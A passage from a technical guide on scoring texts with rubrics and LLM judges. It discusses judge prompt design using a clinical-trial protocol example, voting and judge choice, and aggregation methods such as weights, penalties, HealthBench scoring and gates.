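To evaluate Rubricon, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers with its rubrics and with rubrics written by experts, including the physicians behind HealthBench. They measured how well the rankings matched on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Across four benchmarks, the average was 0.364 for the selected draft, 0.408 after one round of adding and pruning, and 0.428 after two. The method of Shen and colleagues reached 0.393. Combining all five drafts gave 0.402, but used about 103 constraints per task against Rubricon's 32. Rubricon is the best of the automatic methods in this comparison, but 0.428 is still a modest match.

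Removing duplicate constraints remained difficult. Tkachenko and colleagues ran several model-based checks for duplicates. Deleting every constraint that any check flagged removed some that were distinct, while deleting only those that all the checks flagged left duplicates behind.

Expert rubrics have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry section because its expert constraints were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that HealthBench's human-written answers didn't score highly on its rubrics. Even so, Mehta and colleagues cite an accuracy gap of about 27 percentage points between human-written and model-written rubrics with the same judge, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review what Rubricon produces.

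The case for expert review is even stronger for a methodological standard, because Rubricon's pruning rule selects constraints that separate strong models from weak ones, whether or not the standard requires them. If a stronger model writes concise protocols and omits the data-sharing plan more often than a weaker model does, the rule could delete the constraint on data sharing, even though SPIRIT requires the plan. A model can usefully draft the wording, examples and near misses for each item, but the choice of which items to keep should follow the standard.

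Experts can contribute to a rubric without writing all of it. Yoshida and colleagues inferred constraints from reviewers' margin comments on drafts, then tested whether a model using those constraints could predict the comments on new drafts. The average score for how closely the predictions matched, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.93 with the refined rubric across nine tasks. Most of these tasks used synthetic drafts and comments, so the result is only suggestive for real reviewers. The approach could still help identify the unwritten expectations that a research group or journal adds to a published standard.

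## How an LLM judge checks a constraint

Constraint C4 in the trial-protocol example, on allocation concealment, is now worded specifically enough for a language model to apply. The evaluator sends it to the judge with the protocol and receives a verdict, but must first decide what else to send, whether to ask for evidence and reasons, how many constraints to include in one call, and how many times to ask. Some of these choices change the verdicts a good deal, while others have less effect than their popularity suggests.

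### What goes into the prompt

The judge needs at least the constraint and the text, and most evaluators add the original task. For research reports, Peng and colleagues supplied the user's question, the finished report and one constraint. For coding agents, which edit software by running tools, they supplied the whole record of the work, including every message, tool call and tool result. The reports averaged about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the coding records averaged about 49,400, roughly the length of a short novel.

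The prompt also needs rules for reading constraints. Under the template in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a text must meet every part of a constraint that has several parts, but it needn't include every example that follows "such as" or "including". Another rule covers constraints that describe a fault, such as "The protocol lets the enrolling staff hold the list of assignments". A good protocol does not meet this constraint, so the judge has to answer "not met" even though that looks like a bad mark. The default prompt in the Autorubric toolkit by Rao and Callison-Burch adds that a text does not commit a fault by warning against it.

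Some evaluators include a few human-graded texts in the judge's prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash give 819 verdicts on students' chemistry answers, with and without five graded examples. The examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. On a set of chatbot conversations, removing the examples lowered two judges' accuracy by 0.6 and 2.7 percentage points and raised a third's by 2.1.

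A reference answer can help much more, at least for judging overall quality. *RAVEL* (2026) tested whether a judge could tell which of two pieces of writing human graders had scored higher, then removed parts of the judge's prompt one at a time. The reference gave the largest gain, 36% on end-to-end writing tasks, compared with 11% to 13.5% for the rubric and the list of traits to assess. But that test ranked pairs using scores from 1 to 5, and a reference may add less to a yes/no constraint, which already contains much of the same information. A sound trial protocol can also take many forms, so a judge that compares it with a single reference protocol may penalise harmless differences.

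### A specimen prompt and reply

A prompt for C4 could look like this:

> Decide whether the trial protocol below meets one constraint. Judge only this constraint.
>
> **Task:** Write a protocol for a randomised trial of a new blood-pressure drug.
>
> **Constraint C4:** The protocol states how the staff who enrol participants will receive each assignment, in enough detail for a reader to tell whether those staff could learn it in advance.
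>
> **Not enough:** how the random order is generated; who is blinded after assignment; a promise of concealment with no method given; envelopes, unless the protocol says they are opaque and sealed.
>
> **Protocol:** (full text)
>
> Search the whole protocol. Copy the passage most relevant to the constraint, or write "none". Explain in one or two sentences whether it meets the constraint. Then give your verdict: "met", "not met" or "cannot assess". If the protocol doesn't address the constraint, the verdict is "not met". Use "cannot assess" only if part of the protocol is missing or unreadable.
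>
> Reply in JSON with the fields "constraint", "evidence", "reason" and "verdict", in that order.

JSON is a plain-text format with named fields, which lets a program pick out the verdict without having to interpret the prose around it. For protocol A, which fails C4, the judge might return:

```
{
  "constraint": "C4",
  "evidence": "A statistician will prepare the allocation list by
    computer, in blocks of four. Outcome assessors will not know
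    which treatment a patient received.",
  "reason": "The passage covers how the order is generated and who
    is blinded afterwards. It does not say how an assignment reaches
    the staff who enrol patients.",
  "verdict": "not met"
}
```

The quoted passage nearly meets the constraint but doesn't, and similar passages caused errors when older models checked trial reports against CONSORT. A reader who sees only "not met" has to search the protocol to check the verdict, but one who also sees the evidence and reason can check it in seconds.

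The format also prevents some clerical errors. When a call contained several constraints, Peng and colleagues required each verdict to repeat its constraint's identifier, so that one skipped item wouldn't shift all the verdicts after it. If their program still couldn't parse a reply, they assigned a verdict at random and kept the case in the results. That is reasonable when measuring judges, but an evaluator grading a real protocol should ask the judge again.

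### Evidence and reasons

A clear advantage of quoted evidence is that a program can check whether the passage occurs in the text. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring system built around this check. The system divides the text into sentences or paragraphs, requires the judge to cite evidence for its decisions on a checklist, and tests the citations mechanically.

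The evidence step had a modest effect on accuracy. When Hong and colleagues removed it, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, agreement with human scores fell by about 0.02 on three tasks and 0.05 on a fourth. On essays, for example, it fell from 0.708 to 0.683. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The standard errors after the removal were between 0.02 and 0.04, so the falls could be partly due to chance, although agreement fell on all four tasks.

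A judge can quote a passage accurately and still reach a verdict that the quotation doesn't support, as it would if it read the passage above carelessly. If the judge says something is missing, it can only cite the nearest passage, and a reader who doubts the verdict still has to search the rest of the text. Rao and Callison-Burch also warn that a model's explanation may be an after-the-fact rationalisation, so a sensible reason doesn't prove that the judge relied on it.

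The specimen puts the reason before the verdict because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so a reason written after the verdict can't influence it. Autorubric's default reply puts the verdict first, as does Peng and colleagues' prompt for research reports, but their prompt for coding records puts the reasoning first. The order probably matters less for the many recent models that reason privately before replying. All but one of the judges that Peng and colleagues tested did this, and the best of them matched the human annotators on research reports with the verdict-first prompt.

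### Letting the judge abstain

A judge that must choose between "met" and "not met" will produce a verdict even when half the protocol is missing. An option to abstain avoids this, but the prompt has to restrict it, or the judge may abstain on every difficult case. Autorubric's prompt reserves abstention for problems such as missing attachments and garbled text, and instructs the judge not to abstain when the text fails the constraint.

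The right rule also depends on the constraint. As in the earlier comparison of reporting and soundness, a response that only promises to conceal something fails C4, but the judge can't assess the soundness constraint from that promise alone.

The evaluator then has to decide how an abstention affects the score. Autorubric can leave the constraint out, give it partial credit, count it as zero or treat it as a failure. Suppose a protocol meets seven of ten constraints, fails two, and the judge abstains on one. The satisfaction rate is 78% if the evaluator leaves out the abstention, 75% with half credit and 70% with none. Autorubric leaves it out by default, which can reward vagueness. A protocol that merely promises concealment would lose nothing on the soundness constraint if the judge abstained, while one that gives the enrolling nurse the list would fail it.

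Peng and colleagues offered no such option. They had already discarded the ambiguous or unverifiable constraints, about 6% of the total, including demands for the "most up-to-date" information with no reference date. Evaluators who keep such constraints in a rubric can expect less reliable verdicts than they found.

### Reasoning first, one constraint at a time

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested two of these choices together on a benchmark of 3,486 cases, each consisting of an instruction, a response and one constraint. Two judges graded a sample of the cases in four ways. They received either one constraint per call or the whole list, and gave either a bare verdict or their reasoning first. Their balanced accuracy was:

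| Procedure | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole list, reasoning first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One constraint per call, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One constraint per call, reasoning first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Asking the judge for its reasoning added 7 to 9 points, and using separate calls added 7 to 12. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge is more likely to miss items when it checks a whole list at once, and that having to give reasons makes it base its decisions on evidence.

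However, the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. Most of the labels come from other language models. Four judges, including GPT-4.1, first checked every response against its whole list of constraints, and the researchers discarded the cases on which all four agreed. The judges then rechecked the disputed cases one constraint at a time, giving reasons. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the label, which gave 2,034 "easy" cases. For the rest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 cases on which those two agreed became the "hard" set.

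The benchmark therefore contains only cases where checking the whole list had led to a dispute, and separate calls had resolved all the easy ones. The problem is worse for GPT-4.1 because the easy labels match its earlier verdicts under the best of the four procedures. Its 95.7% on easy cases with that procedure mostly measures how consistently it repeats those verdicts.

Qwen2.5-32B had no part in the labelling, yet it also did better with separate calls, scoring 88.0% against 77.2% on the easy cases. On the hard cases, where separate calls had not determined the labels, the advantage shrank to about 5 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 4 for GPT-4.1. It is credible that separate calls help, but a gain of 12 points is too much to expect on ordinary texts. Human annotators checked 160 of the labels and agreed with only 85% of them.

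An earlier experiment used labels from people. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, had GPT-4-Turbo check 982 constraints from real users' requests. They scored it by averaging its F1 on met and on unmet constraints:

| Procedure | Average F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, reasoning first | 72.0% | $4.10 |
| One constraint per call, verdict only | 72.6% | $6.50 |
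| One constraint per call, reasoning first | 79.0% | $8.30 |

Checking each constraint in a separate call without reasoning was barely better than checking the whole list in one call with reasoning, but separate calls with reasoning were clearly best. The task was hard for people too, with two groups of crowd workers agreeing at a kappa of only 0.44.

Newer models seem to depend less on separate calls for each criterion or on extra reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent low-cost LLM judges with Jev, a "decision model" that reads a whole rubric at once and returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The test used 5,003 cases from nine sets of human-graded texts, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. With one criterion per call, the LLM judges were significantly more accurate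 than Jev in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4. When they read the whole rubric at once, they were significantly more accurate in 3 and significantly less accurate in 4. Asking them for more reasoning didn't change the overall result either. Separate calls cost between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric calls.

Jev's results show that a judge can reach similar accuracy without written reasons, but not that reasoning is useless, since Jev was trained specifically for this kind of decision and its developer hasn't disclosed the data. Jev processed all nine sets for about six cents, while the LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much with separate calls.

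The length and structure of the text probably explain much of the disagreement about batching (putting several constraints in one call). Seven of the nine sets that Rao and Callison-Burch used contain no text longer than 1,114 words. Peng and colleagues tested batching on much longer material, using six judges and a fifth of their cases. On research reports, four constraints per call changed balanced accuracy by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. On coding records, every judge did worse with four or five constraints per call. GLM-5.1 lost 23 points with four constraints and 35 with five.

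A coding record may contain dozens of steps, and the judge may have to inspect all of them for each constraint. A trial protocol can also be long, but it usually covers allocation concealment in one or two places, so it is closer to a research report. An evaluator could reasonably try batching three or four constraints per call on a sample of protocols, and keep batching only if the verdicts match those from separate calls.

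### Choosing the judge

Changing the judge can shift a satisfaction rate more than a real difference between the tested models does. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the judges checked the whole list of constraints at once without reasoning, the satisfaction rate was 80% with GPT-4o and 55% with GPT-5.1. When they reasoned and checked the constraints in separate calls, the three judges' rates ranged from 62% to 74%. The better procedure roughly halved the gap, but 12 points is still enough to reverse many rankings if two evaluators use different judges.

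On the hard cases of RubricEval, o3 scored highest with 84.8%, followed by Gemini-3-Pro with 83.0%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 56%. These scores aren't a reliable guide to which judge to choose, because the way the benchmark was built favoured o3 and disadvantaged Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because o3 helped to set the labels, any mistake it shared with DeepSeek-R1 counts as correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four judges whose disagreements defined the hard cases, so at least one of those four was wrong on every case. DeepSeek-R1 also helped to set the labels but scored only 73.6%. It had read the other judges' reasons when labelling but had to work without them in the test.

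Peng and colleagues' benchmark, RuVerBench, is a better guide because people labelled all of its cases. These are the balanced accuracies of some of the judges, which the researchers tested in spring 2026:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
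| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judge also comes close to the human average on coding records, but no single judge is best on both reports and coding records. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, does fairly well on reports but falls far behind on coding records. The human average for coding combines hired annotators, who scored 94.8%, and an internal team, who scored 86.2%. GPT-5.4 scored between the two groups. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because an error that both groups made would count as correct in the final labels.

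Accuracy also varied with the type of constraint. GPT-5.4 was 95.1% accurate on constraints about the format of research reports but 86.4% accurate on constraints about their logic. Accuracy is likely to be closer to the lower figure when a rubric is mostly about reasoning.

### Two common errors

Peng and colleagues examined the leading judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. One is *partial satisfaction*, where the judge accepts a text that contains only some of what the constraint requires. For example, one constraint required a table row to include a study's title, its use of an F-test and its findings on industry diversification. The judge accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. For C4, the same mistake would be accepting "sealed envelopes" when the protocol never says they are opaque.

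In *requirement expansion*, the judge adds a demand that the constraint doesn't contain. One research report described filters that catch code copied from public sources, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the report as failing because it didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard. A judge would make the same mistake on C4 if it failed a protocol with a secure web service because the protocol never used the word "concealment".

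Judges also sometimes apply a general standard of good behaviour instead of the constraint. One coding constraint required the agent to address the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English, which is generally a sensible reason to reply in English.

Peng and colleagues tested two prompts with six judges. The strict prompt told the judge to be strict, to reduce partial satisfaction, and the flexible prompt told it to accept equivalent wording, to reduce requirement expansion. On coding records, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but it lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. The flexible prompt lowered five of the six judges. On research reports, neither prompt changed any judge by more than 4 points.

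These figures are noisy because the full coding set has only 145 unmet constraints. The subset for this test probably had about 30, so a few changed verdicts can move balanced accuracy by several points. Even so, a strict prompt isn't a safe default, because a judge that already invents requirements will probably invent more when told to be strict. Specific near misses, like those in the specimen prompt, correct a known mistake more precisely.

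### Asking more than once

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same case from one run to the next. A common remedy is to ask several times and take the majority verdict. If each answer is independently correct with probability *p*, the probability that a majority of three is correct is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term covers three correct answers, and the second covers exactly two. The same reasoning extends to more votes:

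| Chance that one answer is correct | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |

Voting makes the judge's usual answer more likely to win, whether that answer is right or wrong. Once voting has removed the occasional errors, only the consistent ones remain, and more votes make those more likely.

Peng and colleagues found this pattern in practice. With five votes on coding records, five of the six judges gained between 0.3 and 4.3 points. Going from five votes to nine changed little for most of them. On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points with any number of votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on coding records with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. Its answers were wrong more often than right for about a fifth of the coding constraints. On those constraints, a single answer was correct 10.5% of the time, and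 a majority of five was correct only 4.4% of the time. Three to five votes is therefore a sensible starting number, and an evaluator can stop sooner if the first answers settle the result.

Consistent errors might cancel out if the votes come from different models. Peng and colleagues' results look encouraging, with an average overlap of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records between the errors of Gemini-3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the other two too lenient, while on research reports Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one.

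But these overlaps are still higher than chance would produce. Suppose overlap means the cases both judges get wrong, as a share of the cases at least one gets wrong. If two judges independently err on a fraction *e* of cases, the expected overlap is *e*² / (2*e* − *e*²), or *e* / (2 − *e*). The three judges' balanced accuracies suggest error rates of about 7% on reports and 13% on coding records, which would give overlaps of about 4% and 7%. The observed overlaps are three to four times as large, so the judges do share some weaknesses.

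Rao and Callison-Burch found much stronger evidence of shared errors in their comparison with Jev. They took 84 of Jev's most confident errors, all from texts graded mainly on scales with several levels, and checked how three LLM judges had answered. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been unrelated. Some of these may not be plain mistakes. Where several people had graded the text, they had usually disagreed on these cases, and the human graders may have followed conventions that the models never saw. The lack of ambiguous constraints in RuVerBench may be one reason why the judges' errors overlapped less there.

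Panels of judges have produced little benefit so far. In the same study, Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel that was significantly more accurate than its best member. A weak member can also make a panel less accurate than its best judge. In their earlier tests with Autorubric, Gemini-3-Flash alone chose the correct label 60.4% of the time on the chatbot conversations. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when they combined its votes with those of GPT-5.4-nano (51.0% accurate alone) and Llama-3.1-8B (19.4%).

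## The average satisfaction rate as a score

The evaluator has to combine the judge's verdicts into a score. The average satisfaction rate counts every constraint equally, which is why protocols A and B both scored 70% with no failures in common. Other ways of combining the same verdicts can rank A higher, rank B higher or fail both.

### Weights

The *weighted satisfaction rate* gives each constraint *j* a weight *w*ⱼ, and divides the weight the text has earned by the total weight available:

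weighted satisfaction rate = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

With equal weights, this formula gives the plain satisfaction rate. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Autorubric on ResearcherBench, which uses the formula to score answers to 65 questions about AI research. Its 931 constraints have weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding).

Suppose an evaluator cares mainly about whether the trial's main result will be trustworthy. The evaluator gives a weight of 3 to the primary outcome (C1), the random sequence (C3), allocation concealment (C4) and the primary analysis (C7), and a weight of 1 to the other six constraints, for a total of 18. Protocol A loses 3 points for concealment and 1 each for missing data and harms, so it scores 13/18, or 72%. Protocol B fails three constraints, each with a weight of 1, so it scores 15/18, or 83%.

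A doctor deciding whether to enrol a patient might instead give a weight of 3 to C1, C5 (blinding), C6 (eligibility) and C7. Protocol A then scores 15/18, or 83%, and B scores 11/18, or 61%. The verdicts are the same in both calculations and only the weights differ, so a weighted score means little unless the evaluator publishes the weights with it, and preferably fixes them before reading any texts.

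### Penalties

A constraint that describes a fault can have a negative weight. In Autorubric's formula, *S* is the sum of the weights, positive and negative, of the constraints the text meets. *W*₊ is the sum of the positive weights, and *W*₋ is the sum of the negative weights with their minus signs removed.

| Constraints in the rubric | Score |
|---|---|
| At least one with a positive weight | *S* / *W*₊, clipped to between 0 and 1 |
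| Only ones with negative weights | 1 + *S* / *W*₋, clipped to between 0 and 1 |
| None with a weight other than zero | 0 |

Clipping replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. A rubric might have two positive constraints worth 5 points each and a 4-point penalty for letting the enrolling nurse hold the list of assignments. A protocol that meets one positive constraint and incurs the penalty scores (5 − 4) / 10, or 10%.

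With the penalty, a blank page scores zero, because avoiding a fault earns no points. If the evaluator had instead written the penalty as an ordinary constraint worth 4 points, "The protocol does not let the enrolling nurse hold the list", a blank page would meet it and score 4/14, or 29%. In a rubric made up only of penalties, the score starts at 1 and a blank page gets full marks, so such a rubric needs a separate check that the text completes the task.

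### What goes in the denominator

Marking a constraint as not applicable removes it from the denominator, which can lower the score of a text that would have met it and raise the score of one that would have failed it. Suppose nobody in the trial will be blinded, and protocol A says so but protocol B doesn't mention blinding. An evaluator who counts A's statement as meeting C5 gives both protocols 70%, as before. One who marks C5 as not applicable to an unblinded trial gives A 6/9, or 67%, and B 7/9, or 78%.

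When constraints are weighted, dropping one removes its whole weight, so dropping one heavy constraint can change the score more than dropping several light ones. Dropping a positive constraint also makes penalties harsher, because they are divided by a smaller total. In the nurse example, the score rises from 10% to 20% if the evaluator drops the positive constraint that the protocol failed. If the evaluator drops the one it met, the score falls to (0 − 4) / 5, which is clipped to zero.

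When few constraints remain, skipping one can change a score under Autorubric's formula from zero to full marks. A rubric might have one positive constraint worth 3 and one penalty of 3. A text that neither meets the constraint nor incurs the penalty scores 0/3, or zero. If the judge abstains on the positive constraint and the software skips it, only the penalty is left, so the score starts at 1 and the same text gets full marks. This is unlikely in a rubric of thirty constraints, but quite possible in one that an evaluator has filtered down to a single topic.

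Filtering can also leave an output with no constraints, so its average satisfaction rate is undefined. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, graded 3,474 summaries of medical information. Fourteen had no constraints on accuracy or completeness. In a further analysis without constraints about referring people to care, 247 had none left. The study excluded these summaries, while Autorubric's formula would have scored them zero.

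### Averaging over many texts

An evaluator with many texts can calculate a satisfaction rate for each one and average the rates, or pool all the constraints and calculate a single rate. The two methods agree if every text has the same number of applicable constraints. Otherwise they can rank models in opposite orders:

| | Text 1 (4 constraints) | Text 2 (16 constraints) | Average of the two rates | Pooled rate |
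|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4 met (100%) | 8 met (50%) | 75% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Model Y | 2 met (50%) | 14 met (87.5%) | 69% | 16/20 = 80% |

Pooling gives the second text four times the influence of the first because its rubric is four times as long. InFoBench pools its questions. The medical benchmark HealthBench averages over conversations, so each conversation counts equally. The choice matters when rubrics vary a lot in length. Google's summaries had between 2 and 48 constraints each, so pooling would give the longest rubric 24 times the weight of the shortest.

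Averaging text by text is usually better for measuring how well a model serves a typical user, since a user with a simple request matters as much as one with a complicated request. Pooling is more natural when the constraints themselves are of interest, for example when an editor wants to know what share of all required items a journal's authors report.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench is a large benchmark that combines most of these choices. Its physician-written rubrics have a median of 11 constraints per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark. Most constraints apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" constraints recur across many. GPT-4.1 checks each constraint in a separate request.

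Every constraint has a value between −10 and +10 points. Constraints that describe content to avoid have negative values, and they made up about 30% of the 41,180 HealthBench constraints that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied to Google's summaries. The score for a conversation is the total points of the constraints the response meets, divided by the total points of all constraints with positive values.

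Suppose a user describes chest pain. A response earns 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining why the symptoms are urgent and 4 for plain language, and it loses 8 for suggesting that the user wait until morning. A response that explains the urgency in plain language but suggests waiting scores (6 + 4 − 8) / 20, or 10%. One that only suggests waiting scores −40%.

Published accounts differ on how to score that −40%. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips every response to between 0 and 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows what it describes as the official protocol and lets single conversations score below zero. If a model scores −40% on one conversation and 90% on another, its average is 25% without clipping and 45% with each response clipped. Clipping each response also means that further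 harmful advice doesn't lower the score of a response that has already reached zero. Clipping only the final average avoids this, and *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that evaluates medical AI, uses that method for the newer HealthBench Professional.

HealthBench also has a worst-of-several score, which measures reliability. The evaluator collects several responses to the same conversation, keeps the lowest score, and averages these lowest scores over all conversations. If four responses score 80%, 75%, 70% and 15%, their average is 60% but the worst is 15%. The worst score matters because a patient sees only one response and can't tell which of the four it is.

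OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives scores for HealthBench and three variants. HealthBench Hard contains difficult conversations, HealthBench Consensus uses the shared constraints, and HealthBench Professional covers 525 queries from clinicians. OpenAI gives the scores before an adjustment for length in brackets.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 (50.9) | 55.0 (52.1) |
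| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 (21.3) | 31.4 (27.1) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 (94.6) | 95.5 (95.3) |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 (40.7) | 54.0 (56.6) |

The score depends heavily on which conversations and constraints the benchmark contains. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 95.5 on one variant and 31.4 on another, which is a good reason not to read a score of 55.0 as meaning that a model is 55% of the way to being a good doctor.

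OpenAI adjusts for length because a longer response has more chances to meet positive constraints, even if it is no more useful. The adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character response unchanged. On the main benchmark, HealthBench, it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length and adds points at the same rate for shorter responses. GPT-5.6 Sol's responses averaged 1,514 characters, so it gained (2,000 − 1,514) / 500 × 2.99, or about 2.9 points. Its predecessor wrote longer responses and gained only 0.5. About 2.4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6-point improvement on HealthBench therefore came from writing less. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment only reduced the improvement from 15.9 points to 15.6.

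Older scores are hard to compare with these. In an earlier chart that doesn't mention a length adjustment, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for the reasoning model o3. Longer answers or more time spent reasoning may explain why o3 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

By November 2026, HealthBench no longer separated current models well. *InclusionMed* tested eight of them on HealthBench and dropped the benchmark for that reason, but kept HealthBench Professional. Among the top ten models overall, the median score on HealthBench Professional was 69.1 for conversations about communicating with patients and 47.0 for those involving medical calculations. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0 and 56.3, respectively, so there is still room to improve.

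Errors in the benchmark may explain some of the remaining gap. *Position* (2026) compared 1,135 constraints from HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical constraints, 881 (89%) had support in a specific guideline passage, but 28 contradicted the guideline. A response that follows the guideline can lose points on those 28, and the scoring formula treats this the same as a real mistake.

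### Letting one success make up for another failure

An average lets success on one constraint compensate for failure on another, and the weights determine by how much. With the first set of weights above, a protocol that omits allocation concealment scores the same as one that omits its plans for missing data, harms and data sharing. An evaluator who uses this average therefore treats the first omission as being as serious as the other three combined, which may be reasonable or badly wrong.

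Compensation is easiest to defend when each constraint is useful on its own and someone will fix the text before anyone relies on it. A draft protocol that meets nine of ten constraints usually needs less work than one that meets five, so the satisfaction rate is a rough measure of the work left. Compensation is also defensible in training. Mehta and colleagues point out that a response meeting 28 of 30 constraints should receive more reward than one meeting 15, because the model can learn from the difference.

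The assumption fails when one fault ruins the rest. Without allocation concealment, the two groups may differ from the start, and an excellent plan for sharing the data won't correct that. A reviewer of the draft protocol could fix the problem by asking for one more paragraph, but readers of the finished trial can't. So the average is much better suited to reviewing early drafts than to making the final decision to approve a trial.

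Averaging over texts also lets high scores on one topic offset low scores on another. On HealthBench Professional, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 59.5 on conversations that tested medical understanding but 21.0 on those about safety and ethics, a low score that an overall average would largely hide.

### Choosing the weights by comparison

Unequal weights reduce the problem if the evaluator can find good ones. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with equal weights. One response correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another names the wrong city but scores higher because it includes a heading and a friendly closing. With one constraint each for the answer, the heading and the closing, the scores would be 33% and 67%.

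An evaluator can ask a language model to assign weights directly, but Yang and colleagues doubt that a model can consistently judge a whole list at once, so they ask it only which of two constraints matters more for the task. The model compares every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a preference counts only if both answers agree. They record the results in a table, where the entry for constraints *i* and *j* is a fixed number α if *i* is more important, 1/α if *j* is, and 1 if neither is.

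Ideally, each entry would equal the ratio of the two weights. In the Paris example, suppose α is 3. Suppose also that the model judges the correct answer more important than either extra, and the extras equally important. The weights are then in the ratio 3:1:1, or 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The correct response now scores 60% and the wrong one 40%.

For larger tables, there may be no set of weights that reproduces every entry. The method then takes the table's principal eigenvector, which is the set of positive weights that stays in the same proportions when multiplied by the table. It measures the remaining inconsistency with

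consistency index = (λ − *K*) / (*K* − 1)

where *K* is the number of constraints and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which that multiplication scales the weights. λ equals *K* when the entries are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. With three constraints and α = 3, a clear order from most to least important gives an index of about 0.07. A circular set of preferences, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, gives about 0.67. If the index is too high relative to that of random tables of the same size, the model compares all the pairs again after seeing its earlier answers and reasons.

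Yang and colleagues report that this method beat equal weights and several other weighting methods on six benchmarks that test whether a score picks the response people prefer. The method needs *K*(*K* − 1) comparisons per round, which is 90 for ten constraints and 870 for thirty. This number doesn't grow with the number of responses, because the weights depend only on the task and the rubric.

Even with weighting, several minor constraints can together outweigh a major one. If the Paris rubric had four stylistic constraints instead of two, the constraint on correctness would have 3/7 of the total weight. A wrong answer that met all four stylistic constraints would then score 57%, while a correct answer that met none of them would score 43%.

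### Counting one fault twice

Overlapping constraints distort an average in a similar way. In another example from Yang and colleagues, one response explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer opening hours, while another mostly makes a recommendation. The recommendation earns credit under three overlapping constraints, so the less informative response gets the higher average.

For example, suppose the evaluator adds an eleventh constraint, "The protocol explains how recruiting staff will remain unaware of the next assignment". It sounds like a new requirement but repeats C4 in different words. Protocol A fails it and drops from 70% to 64% (7/11), while Protocol B meets it and rises from 70% to 73% (8/11). B now leads by nine points, although the evaluator has learned nothing new about either protocol.

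Comparing constraints in pairs doesn't reliably fix this. A model comparing two overlapping constraints may rate them equally important, which gives them equal weights but leaves both in the total. It is safer to merge them or to divide one constraint's weight between them. An evaluator who wants concealment to count double can give it a weight of 2, which makes the choice explicit.

### Gates and caps

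A *gate* is a constraint that a text must meet regardless of how it does on the others. If C4 is a gate, protocol A fails outright, and B keeps its 70%, or 83% with the first set of weights. An evaluator can also skip the remaining checks once a text has failed a gate. However, one wrong verdict from the judge on a gate can make a good text fail.

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use gates together with a milder rule. Their benchmark contains 100 programming tasks in which AI agents make changes to large, unfamiliar codebases. Each task has a median of ten weighted constraints, and the engineer who wrote the task can mark some constraints as "blockers" and add gates that have no weight of their own. The score for one attempt is:

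| What the attempt fails | Score |
|---|---|
| Any gate | 0 |
| No gate, but a blocker | The weighted rate or the task's cap, whichever is lower |
| No gate and no blocker | The weighted rate |

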